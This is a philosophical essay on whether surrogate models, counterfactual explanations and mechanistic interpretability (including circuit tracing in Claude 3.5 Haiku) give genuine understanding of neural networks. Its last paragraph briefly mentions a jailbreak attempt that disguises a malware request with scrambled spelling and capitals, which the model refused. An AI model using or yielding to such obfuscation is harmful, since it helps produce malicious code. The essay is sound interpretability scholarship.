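An auditor can learn how an applicant's address affects a neural network's verdict by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the address, even if she knows nothing about the network's hidden layers. Whether she understands the network depends on what understanding requires. Several philosophers of science think that people show their understanding of a system by what they can do with it.

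### Understanding as successful use

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External representations and scientific understanding*, defend an account of this kind. As Páez quotes them, someone who understands a thing can say what would have happened under different circumstances, what will happen if someone changes the circumstances, and how to bring about a result she wants. Someone who understood a credit network could therefore predict its decisions, answer what-if questions about them, and find a change that would turn a refusal into an approval.

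A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose a network uses only home addresses, approving every loan applicant in the north of a town and none in the south. Of last year's 1,000 applicants, 960 either lived in the north and earned at least 25,000 or lived in the south and earned less. A loan officer using the surrogate rule "approve if income is at least 25,000" would predict 96 percent of the decisions correctly. But if a refused applicant from the south asked whether a raise to 30,000 would get her the loan, the officer would say yes. That answer would be wrong for every applicant who stayed in the south. A fidelity score measures how well the rule predicts ordinary cases, which is the easiest of the three tests.

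Ylikoski had earlier called understanding a behavioural concept. We judge whether people understand something by how they perform, and they may have acquired the ability in different ways. On this view, a feeling of understanding does not by itself show that someone understands. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart cites the philosopher J. D. Trout's warning that people have had this feeling about explanations that explain very little by present standards. The officer with the income rule might well have it too, since her predictions are nearly always correct.

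Páez adopts the account for machine learning and adds that people also show they understand a system when they can repair it, improve it, profit from it or game it. He thinks that surrogate trees help because a user can follow the branches that do not lead to the actual verdict and see what would have happened in other cases. He also treats the correct use of a surrogate as evidence that the user understands the target. That is too generous, because the loan officer used her income rule correctly every time, and she would have to succeed with the network itself to show that she understands it.

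### Whether successful use requires truth

Páez's other source is Henk de Regt's 2017 theory of scientific understanding. According to de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that is consistent, fits the data, and comes from a theory they find intelligible. A theory is intelligible to people who can see roughly what follows from it without doing an exact calculation.

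What counts as intelligible changes over time. In the seventeenth century, most scientists found a theory of mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact. After the success of Newton's theory of gravitation, their eighteenth-century successors took action at a distance as the model of intelligibility. De Regt does not think that one group's standard was right and the other's wrong.

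The two accounts differ over whether understanding requires truth. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski still require understanding to be factive, so someone who draws false what-if conclusions lacks understanding to that extent. De Regt asks only for consistency and agreement with the data, which a false theory can have. Páez sides with de Regt. He argues that many what-if claims cannot be checked, because the situations they describe never happen. We accept such claims because they follow from a theory or a causal model, neither of which we can ever fully confirm.

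This worry is reasonable for claims about what the climate would have been like without the industrial revolution. It is much weaker for claims about a black box, because the bank, at least, can rerun its system on an altered application. Páez gives up the truth requirement in a field where what-if claims are unusually easy to check.

He could have kept the requirement without much weakening the case for surrogates. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski set out to show how models with literally untrue assumptions can still provide factive explanations. A surrogate tree might do so, even if it described none of the network's workings correctly, as long as it gave the right answers to a stated range of what-if questions. Its user would then believe only true things about what the network does.

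Neither account supports Páez's plan to replace explanation with understanding. De Regt's definition mentions an explanation, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski build theirs on a theory of explanation. Páez takes the idea of successful use from them but drops the connection with explanation. He can do this, but he then needs his own reason to think that the abilities amount to understanding without an explanation.

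It is also hard to decide what help a person may use when we judge her understanding. A loan officer with the bank's system on her desk could answer every what-if question correctly by typing in the altered application. If performance alone counts, she understands the system perfectly, although she may be unable to say anything about it once she goes home. Beisbart considers a similar case, in which a scientist draws her conclusions by running a network, and argues that strictly speaking only the scientist and the computer together could have the understanding. We usually want to know what people understand without such help.

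If so, surrogates have a use that rerunning the system does not. An officer cannot memorize 3,050 weights, but she can memorize a tree with three tests and apply it while talking with an applicant, although her understanding will only be as good as the tree.

### Sullivan on opacity and evidence

The use of networks in science has also led to a dispute over how much understanding an opaque model allows. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing how the model works. In one of her examples, a climate model has to compute factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. A program can keep a running product, or it can first break 7! down into 7 × 6!, then 6! into 6 × 5!, and so on, and multiply only at the end. A scientist who wants to understand the climate does not need to know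 which method the program uses.

Sullivan makes the same point about the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever more than 70 percent of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, although every coin would have stayed in a mixed neighbourhood. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model on a computer or by hand, or whether anyone can predict a particular coin's path.

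Sullivan argues that understanding depends on evidence that the model is connected to the world. Schelling's board shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences, but it could not help anyone understand why real cities were segregated until researchers found some evidence that people move because of such preferences. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and holds that it limits understanding more than opacity does.

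Sullivan's main example of an opaque network is Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. They tested its predictions for 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, on 76,214 patients, and reported a 15 percent gain in accuracy. One of the researchers said that they could build such models but did not know how the models worked. Sullivan argues that Deep Patient still explains how it is possible to predict many diseases with one model. She grants that it does not explain why a particular patient fell ill, but attributes this to link uncertainty.

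Sullivan allows that a complete black box would provide little understanding. If all we knew about Schelling's model was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, we would learn almost nothing about segregation. She thinks networks are less opaque than this, because builders know how they trained and tested a network and can use methods such as saliency maps to see roughly what it relies on.

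According to Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Räz and Beisbart object that Sullivan's thesis is plausible only if it concerns some degree of objectual understanding. A doctor who learns from Deep Patient that certain test results often precede diabetes has weak objectual understanding, because she grasps a connection within her subject. To understand why a patient developed diabetes, she would need something close to the actual explanation.

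The reply seems right about the strong kind of understanding, though Sullivan could answer that the doctor needs more medical research rather than a more transparent network. As Beisbart has since explained, evidence about the link may not be enough, because researchers may have excellent evidence that a network tracks the correlations between test results and disease and still not know whether it contains anything that would explain the disease.

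With surrogates, the tree is the model and the network is the phenomenon. The main obstacle to understanding the network is uncertainty about whether the tree's tests correspond to anything that affects the network's outputs. The tree is already transparent, so making it shorter or easier to read will not remove that uncertainty. If Sullivan is right, an analyst with a limited budget should spend more of it on checking the tree than on simplifying it.

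### What explanatory understanding would take

Beisbart asks what a scientist understands after training a network and using it to make a correct prediction. He starts with networks that forecast the weather. Weyn and colleagues trained an ensemble of 32 networks on past data for the whole globe, with almost no meteorology built in, and its forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European model.

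We can write such a forecast as an argument. Its premises are that the air had certain temperatures and pressures yesterday and that the atmosphere behaves as the network's function f describes. Its conclusion is that there will be a storm tomorrow. The argument lets us predict the storm, but it explains the storm only if someone can break the premise about f down into laws, causes or mechanisms. Meteorologists can do this for a conventional simulation because they built the equations of fluid motion into it.

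Beisbart collects conditions for explanatory understanding from several theories, so that his result does not depend on any one of them. A person needs an explanation without irrelevant details. The explanation must be correct, at least in its central respects, and she must accept it, have a justification for accepting it, and be able to reason with it. He applies the conditions only to phenomena in the world, but they also fit the case of a loan officer who has the credit tree and wants to know why the network refused someone:

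| Condition | A weather network and a storm | The credit tree and a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Scientists usually cannot tell whether the network contains one | The tree states a reason, but perhaps not the network's |
| Correctness | Good forecasts do not establish it | High fidelity does not establish it |
| Acceptance | Scientists can accept only that an explanation is in there somewhere | The officer can accept the stated reason itself |
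| Ability to reason with it | The network has too many parameters | The tree has only three tests |
| Justification | Usually depends on already knowing much of the explanation | Can come from further runs of the network |

The tree does well on acceptance and ability, where the weather network does badly. Hills lists six abilities in the account of understanding-why that Beisbart uses. A person who understands why something happened can follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can infer the result from the reason and the reason from the result, and can do both again for a slightly different case. An officer can do all of this with the tree. For example, the tree classifies an applicant who earns 20,000 as high risk if she has missed a payment and low risk if she hasn't.

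But Hills requires the explanation to be the right one, and the officer cannot tell from the tree alone whether it is. Beisbart discusses a scientist in a similar position who has a model of what a network does, or has used it so often that she can anticipate its outputs. He grants her some objectual understanding of the phenomenon the network predicts, but not explanatory understanding, because her inferences do not rest on an explanation. By the same reasoning, someone who has only a faithful surrogate gains some objectual understanding of the network but does not yet understand why it refused anyone.

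This verdict is less discouraging for surrogate models than for networks that model the weather, because researchers can experiment on a network much more easily than on the atmosphere. Beisbart describes a study in which Knüsel and Baumberger trained a random forest on climate data and ran it with and without the effects of human activity. Only the run that included those effects reproduced the observed warming, which suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause. Beisbart points out that this inference is safe only if no other relevant factor changes at the same time, and that a data set with few variables can hardly guarantee this.

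An analyst who wants to know whether the missed payment led to the refusal can delete it from the application and run the credit network again with every other entry unchanged. If the network now approves the application, she knows that the missed payment made a difference to the refusal. She chose that entry because of the tree, but it is the second run that justifies her belief that the entry mattered. If we allow that inputs can explain outputs, as Buijsman does, she has begun to understand why the network refused this applicant, though she still does not know what happened between the input and the output.

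Boge similarly estimates that a scientist who studies a network with an XAI model she understands fairly well gains a modest understanding of the network, but not necessarily any understanding of the phenomenon the network is about. For example, a doctor who learned from the diabetes tree how the forest treated nail infections understood the forest better, but she would have misunderstood the disease if she had concluded that the infections protect people from diabetes.

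Boge suggests that scientists who want to understand the phenomenon can find out how the network arrives at its predictions and learn a new method from it, or use what they learn to build a separate, explanatory model that matches the predictions. Some physicists already try to turn what a network has learned into formulas that people can read. Scientists could also learn directly from the network's predictions, without XAI, but Boge expects this to provide much weaker understanding than a suitable explanation would.

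### What the experiments measured

If understanding is an ability, researchers can test whether surrogates provide it. The experiments best known in the philosophical debate are between five and seventeen years old. Páez cites them mainly to show that people learn more from rules and trees than from explanations of single cases.

The earliest study, by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), examined context-aware systems, which respond to the user's situation or activity. According to Páez, users who received decision rules in the form of a tree understood and trusted the system more than users who received counterfactual explanations. The study's title states that "why and why not explanations" both improve intelligibility, so the result shows that contrastive explanations were less useful than the decision rules, not that they were worthless.

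The experiment also does little to settle whether false models provide understanding. People who learn a lot from rules that a system really follows may still be misled by rules that only approximate it. And since understanding and trust rose together, the result does not show whether users would trust a system less if they understood it badly, or would trust any system that came with clear rules.

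Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) showed people saliency maps for a network that classifies images, and asked them to predict its output for new images. The maps provided "very limited help", which suggests that seeing which pixels mattered in one image does not tell people much about how the network will classify another. Páez takes the result as evidence that users of local methods know what caused an output without understanding why.

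They would not necessarily have done better with a surrogate. They would probably have learned little from a tree that tested the brightness of single pixels, either. To show that the trouble was the local method and not the images, researchers would have to compare a tree with a local explanation on the same task, such as loan applications.

Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) came closer to such a comparison. Their participants received advice from a system, and the researchers measured two abilities. They asked participants to identify the factor that had decided the system's advice in a given situation, and to predict its advice in new situations. Páez reports these results, compared with receiving no explanation:

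| Explanation | Identifying the decisive factor | Predicting advice in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals only | No improvement | No improvement |
| Rules only | Improvement | No improvement |

Páez uses the study to argue against counterfactual methods, and the rules did do better. But his own standard is successful use, and by that standard people gained little, because they could not predict the system any better than before. They had learned to name the reason behind a piece of advice, which is closer to knowing why than to understanding why. Rules might still help with prediction, since the task may have been too hard or the effect too small to detect. Even so, the experiment is weak support for surrogates and may even count against them.

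Most developers had not run such tests. Keane and colleagues (2021) surveyed 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, and only 36, or 31 percent, included a user study. They warned that the field was developing technical solutions that might not benefit people in practice. Their figure does not cover surrogates, but Páez had made much the same complaint about those in 2019.

An experiment on surrogates should score people's answers against the target model. The diabetes questionnaire scored them against the surrogate instead. Suppose that a network approves 70 of 100 new applicants, and a loan officer predicts its decisions using a surrogate tree that agrees with it on 92. A questionnaire about the tree would give her full marks, while a test against the network would give her 92. Someone with no explanation who always answered "approved" would score 70, so the tree adds 22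 points. If the officer says before each answer that she is 99 percent sure, her confidence exceeds her performance by 7 points. This gap between felt and measured understanding would be largest on the eight applicants the tree gets wrong.

The researchers should also ask what-if questions and score them separately from predictions. The officer with the income rule would score 96 percent on prediction and zero on questions about raises for applicants in the south. An average of the two scores would hide that her advice to those applicants was always wrong.

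### What different people need to understand

Páez holds that different users need different surrogates. Adapting Elgin's phrase, he says a surrogate should be "causal enough" for its users to see how its parts depend on one another. He expects scientists to need a detailed causal map, while other people may need only a small tree and can tolerate more spurious correlations.

Loan applicants probably cannot tolerate them. The income rule predicted verdicts only because income happened to correlate with address, so its advice was useless to applicants. A bank manager could safely use the rule to forecast how many loans the system will approve next month, as long as income and address stay correlated in the town. The manager and the applicant differ more in which questions they want to ask than in how much detail they can follow.

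Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations to help people act, not just understand. If understanding is successful use, this separates the two too sharply. A loan applicant might learn that she would be approved with debts of 7,000, pay her debts down to that amount and get the loan. She has then successfully changed an output, but she may be unable to predict any other decision or say whether a higher income would have worked as well. She has one of the abilities that make up understanding, to a very small degree, and it may be the only one she cares about.

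Advice on how to reverse a decision must also account for how one change in an applicant's life affects other parts of it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue that this requires knowledge of causes in the world, and admit that people rarely have a full causal model. Páez concludes that applicants need simpler surrogates. But a surrogate fitted to a network's outputs contains no more information about these effects than the network does.

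Boge thinks the purpose of XAI depends more on the setting than on the individual. In medicine, he says, the ultimate aim is to get patients to agree to the most reliable treatment, or to save lives. He cites a conference at which a speaker asked people to choose between a human surgeon with a 15 percent death rate and a robot with a 2 percent death rate that nobody understands. All but one chose the human. An explanation that made people comfortable with the robot would save lives even if it taught them nothing about how the robot works. A feeling of understanding would be enough for that aim, but this makes it dangerous, because the same explanation could make patients comfortable with a robot that is worse than the surgeon.

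According to Boge, the aim in law and ethics is to establish who is responsible. In an example he takes from Baum and colleagues, an automated hiring system ranks an applicant, April, last, and the decisive factor may have been that she is a Black woman. If a method reveals this to the human resources officer and he rejects her anyway, he can be held responsible. A feeling of understanding is useless for this purpose. If a surrogate instead indicated that her lack of experience was the reason, he would approve a discriminatory decision in good faith, and it would be unfair to blame him as if he had known.

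How much checking a surrogate needs also depends on the harm a mistake would do. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* compares a network that recognizes skin cancer with one whose developers claimed it could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The developers of the second network wanted evidence for a theory about hormones before birth, so it mattered to them that the network used the shape of the face. Saliency maps showed that it relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle.

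Doctors already judge moles by their appearance, so the what-if claims that people draw from the cancer network have independent support. The claims about faces are scientifically controversial and resemble older theories that people used to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan concludes that before researchers accept such claims, they need stronger evidence that the claims are true of the world and faithful to how the network works. When the stakes are high, researchers should use a reliable XAI method even if it needs much more computing time than a less reliable one.

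Sullivan writes about scientific research, but banks and courts could apply the same rule to surrogates. A decision tree that matches a film recommendation system 85 percent of the time may be good enough for a curious viewer, since she loses only an evening if it misleads her. Before a bank gives such a tree to applicants it has refused, it should at least take real applications, change the facts the tree cites one at a time, and check whether its own system's decision changes.

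## Whether inspecting a network's internals gives direct understanding, since 2024

Decision trees make useful surrogates for models that take in facts such as incomes and missed payments and return one of a few verdicts. A large language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of only twenty tokens. People can recognize individual words, unlike individual pixels in a scan, but a decision tree test such as "is the ninth word 'not'?" is of little use, because "not" may have the same effect as the eighth or tenth word.

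A decision tree does badly even on a narrow task, such as adding two numbers from 0 to 99. If the tree tests the two numbers separately, each branch collects the problems in which the first number belongs to one set and the second to another. If either set has more than one member, the problems in that branch don't all have the same sum. So a tree that got every sum right would need a separate branch for each of the 10,000 problems, which makes it a table of answers. An analyst could shorten it by allowing tests on the sum, but the tree would then rely on addition, the ability it was supposed to explain.

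### Mechanisms in trained networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a network. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that this is the right way to explain complex networks. They think most XAI researchers look for the best method for each situation. Neither LIME nor a counterfactual explanation shows how the network's parts work together. They argue that people need to know this to foresee how a system will fail on untested inputs.

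One example is CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond to both pictures and writing, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

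Kästner and Crook recommend studying a trained network the way biologists study an organism. Biologists divide what an organism does into smaller functions, look for the parts that perform them, and interfere with those parts to test the explanation. This is the new mechanist approach, which Páez thought did not apply to networks.

Their main case is a group of neurons that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. Detectors of small striped patterns feed detectors of short lines, which feed detectors of longer lines and curves. To rule out that the neurons only recognized particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves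 with different colours and fillings. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand, following their description, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original.

The hand-built network is a demanding test of the description, since it would probably have responded differently if the description had been badly wrong. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, yet a few sentences describe what it does. This counts against the claim that opacity prevents us from learning the truth about a network, at least for this part of it. The description also comes close to what Páez called direct understanding, because it is about the network's own neurons and connections.

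However, Kästner and Crook want holistic explanations, which show how a whole system works. They distinguish these from global explanations, which may cover every input without revealing anything about a system's organization, as the diabetes tree did. The curve study covers only the first five layers of one image classifier, so it is better evidence for the method than for the prospect of a holistic explanation.

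### Building a replacement model

Studying single neurons works less well for language models, where one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, presented a method for dealing with this problem in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace part of the network with a more readable part, study the result, and then test their findings on the original network.

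Most language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token and update the lists layer by layer. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small networks of neurons, process each token's list separately. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a "cross-layer transcoder", made of millions of artificial units called features. A feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

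a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is a token's list of numbers at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) gives the strength of each feature at that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's estimate of the layer's MLP output. E and D are tables of weights. JumpReLU sets a feature to 0 unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features, which keeps most features at 0 so a reader has fewer to consider. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token.

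Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's estimate produces a full replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, the researchers kept only those that the original continued correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. TREPAN's trees reached fidelities of 86 to 96 percent, but they chose among only a few classes, while a language model chooses among a whole vocabulary. The replacement model's small errors in early layers also grow in later ones. Still, a surrogate that gives a different answer on half of these prompts is a weak basis for explaining the original.

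Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt they study. According to Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, this model preserves the original MLP outputs by adding back the reconstruction error. If one number in an MLP's output is 5.0 and the transcoder estimates 4.3, the local model adds a fixed error term of 0.7. All its outputs on that prompt then exactly match the original model's.

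This perfect agreement is no evidence that the features are right. A transcoder with no features would also agree perfectly, because the error terms would supply everything. A more informative measure is the share of the influence on an output that traces back through features to the words of the prompt. In one representative graph for the research model, that share was 61 percent, and the rest started from error terms, which nobody can interpret.

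The researchers also freeze attention in the local model. They record how strongly each token drew on each earlier one and hold these values fixed, along with some scaling factors. A feature's input is then a sum of contributions, each equal to the strength of an earlier feature times a fixed weight. For example, a feature with strength 2 contributes 3 to another feature if the connection between them has weight 1.5. These contributions are the arrows in what Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, tokens, error terms and possible outputs.

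Freezing attention makes the arrows easy to calculate, but the graph cannot explain why the model attended to particular words. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time, traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the important step, in which the model probably attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also does not show how the model chose 1945.

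Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the less influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of all nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The researchers then group similar features by hand. The reader sees a simplified drawing of a reduced graph of a model fitted to another model, so errors could enter at several stages.

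### Adding 36 and 59

One of the clearest cases is how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". In the attribution graph, the calculation splits into parallel paths. One uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Others use the approximate size of the numbers to estimate a sum around 92. Where the paths meet, features become active for 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

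The path for final digits passes through an intermediate feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Ameisen and colleagues show why something like it is necessary. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second, and is active if the total exceeds its threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the four contributions together exceed twice the threshold. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so the feature must be active for at least one of them, although neither sum is 5. So no feature can recognize a sum of 5 in a single step. The original model's neurons also respond to sums of their inputs, so the argument applies to them. Like Buijsman's theorem about fairness, the argument is a short, true explanation of something about a very large network.

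To test whether the original model uses the paths in the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of a chosen group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and recorded what happened later in the network. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the whole path for final digits weakened, but the path for size hardly changed. The model answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was still 9, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the path for size but left the path for final digits intact.

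The experiments support the claim that the paths are separate much better than they support any precise account of what the model does when one is missing. The earlier result could be explained by the model using the remaining 9 twice. But when the researchers suppressed the final 9 instead, the answer was 91, and using the 6 twice would have given 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

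Addition is also an unusually easy case, because researchers can run all 10,000 problems and see exactly when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled features from samples of ordinary text and made numerous mistakes. For example, they took the feature for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5. They expect features for fuzzier subjects, such as a model's reasons for refusing a request, to be harder to label correctly, because nobody can list all the cases.

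### A surrogate for the inside of a network

By Páez's definition, the replacement model does not provide direct understanding, because it is not a literal description of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which contains no transcoder features. The researchers fitted the transcoder to the network much as Craven and Shavlik fitted their trees, but they used the MLP outputs at every layer, not only the final answer. The replacement model is therefore a surrogate, but researchers can use it to derive claims about the inside of the original and then check them, whereas nobody could check a branch of the diabetes tree by suppressing it in the forest.

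Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) name this difference in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states closely match the model's own, layer by layer. A tree may match the model's outputs very well, but it has no layers to compare with the model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at Marr's algorithmic level, whereas Páez places simple surrogates at the computational level.

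Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that an explanation's causal structure must be faithful to the model. They need this condition because an explanation can match a model's states and still get the causes wrong. Suppose that in some network "Copenhagen" activates "Denmark", and "Denmark" activates "Danish". A replacement model could use a single cross-layer feature for "Copenhagen" to produce both "Denmark" and "Danish", and its states would match the network's on ordinary prompts. But if someone suppressed "Denmark", "Danish" would disappear from the network and remain in the replacement.

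Something similar may happen in practice. Ameisen and colleagues compared the cross-layer transcoder with a set of single-layer transcoders on a prompt about capital cities. The single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer, and its graph no longer showed the reinforcement. This makes the graph easier to read, but the researchers acknowledge that it misrepresents the original model if the reinforcement takes place there too.

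They also measured how far such problems spread. On 20 prompts, they removed the features in each graph one at a time and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. In another test, they disturbed the original model and the local replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged further with each layer. The researchers conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level" and leave a lot of room for improvement.

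Some of the experiments on single prompts are weaker tests than they look. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to match the graph, so only effects two or more steps away seriously test it. The researchers also usually intervened at the layers where the effect was largest, and often had to push features well below zero to change an answer. The result for 36 + 59 holds up fairly well despite these problems, because suppressing one path left the other working several steps later. But a successful intervention on chosen features provides little evidence about the rest of the graph.

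Unlike a single fidelity score, the error terms in an attribution graph show how much of a particular answer the features fail to account for. They do not reveal every kind of mistake, because a feature may reproduce the right numbers through the wrong computation, as in the Copenhagen example.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard than Páez did for surrogates. They require mechanistic explanations to be "ontic", which means referring to real entities and not to idealizations that only help people understand or predict. An explanation can therefore cite a transcoder feature only if the feature corresponds to something the network represents. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they say that a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and changing the pattern can make the network treat an input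 as having the property when it doesn't. The experiment that changed 95 to 98 is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku used information about the final 6, but weaker evidence that the particular features the researchers grouped together are the network's own units.

Circuit tracing seems to provide a mixture of direct understanding and indirect evidence. Suppressing certain activity in the network changes the last digit of its answer but preserves the tens digit. This claim is literally true of the network and concerns its internals, so a person who grasps it has some direct understanding. The rest of the graph is indirect evidence until someone tests it.

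Mainly developers and researchers can gain this kind of understanding. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Outsiders also need access to the model's internals. If a model has ready-made transcoders, they can use the software package *circuit-tracer* to build graphs and run interventions, but an applicant who has only a bank's letter can do neither.

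### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tests used in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of a given behaviour. They found that a version of the identifiability problem remains even when researchers can read every weight.

Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it almost exhaustively. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. An explanation has to state which operations the network performs and where it performs them.

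In the first of two strategies, Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, subsets of the neurons and connections that lead from the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron a logical operation consistent with its activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 altogether.

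In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They tested each possible match between an algorithm and the neurons by intervention, changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the neurons, and checking that the outputs still agreed. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

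The first number is less alarming than it looks, because the full network may not rely on a circuit just because that circuit can compute XOR on its own. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed the kind of test that is supposed to settle such questions.

Many of the 159 matches must be different readings of the same activity, since six hidden neurons can hardly hold that many separate mechanisms. Some of the explanations may still be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network might run the algorithm twice in parallel, and then both would be true. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses several paths for one addition.

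It is unclear how far the result applies to large models. When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations under the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. But networks that had to learn several logical operations at once allowed fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models may also allow fewer, since they have a great deal to learn. The largest network the researchers tried distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving out any component.

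### Whether there is one right description

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether researchers should expect a unique answer about which features a network has. Many researchers talk of finding a network's "true" features, and are troubled when a larger dictionary of features splits one feature into several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". None of the features they found was active on all twelve, although one might have expected a general feature for saying "during".

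Williams and colleagues reply that biologists face the same choice and don't see it as a problem. A neuron's firing is a simple event in an account of a brain circuit, but a complicated process in an account of the channels in the neuron's membrane. Neither account is more real, and a researcher chooses between them according to her purpose. They conclude that we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

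This answers the puzzle about "during" well, since a broad feature and the narrower ones that make it up can all be real. But it doesn't explain the XOR result. Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the type of simplification fixed and still found conflicting explanations that passed the same tests. If one person says that a neuron computes AND and another says that it computes OR, a difference in purpose doesn't make them both right.

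Ayonrinde and Jaburi take nearly the opposite view. They hold that a network has a unique ideal explanation, given by its own learned structure, and that researchers try to recover it. But they also say that the best explanation for a particular person depends on the concepts she already has and the precision she needs. Both claims can be true if people seek different approximations to the ideal explanation. But then what people grasp is usually simplified, and it is hard to see how it can be fully ontic. The existence of a unique explanation would also help little if researchers had no test that could tell it from its rivals.

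Work on addition is a more practical example of how such disagreements might go. Kantamneni and Tegmark described how language models add by placing numbers on circles, like the hours on a clock, with separate circles for remainders from different divisors. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as essentially coarse and fine versions of the same method, but some of their important features, such as those for numbers that start with 95, do not fit the circles. The choice of description matters little except where the two differ, and there a researcher can suppress the activity that only one of them includes and see whether the model's answers get worse.

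Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the whole enterprise rests on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize to new cases. Curve detection and two-digit addition fit the conjecture, but people already had simple descriptions of both tasks. In one case where Ameisen and colleagues' method failed, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.
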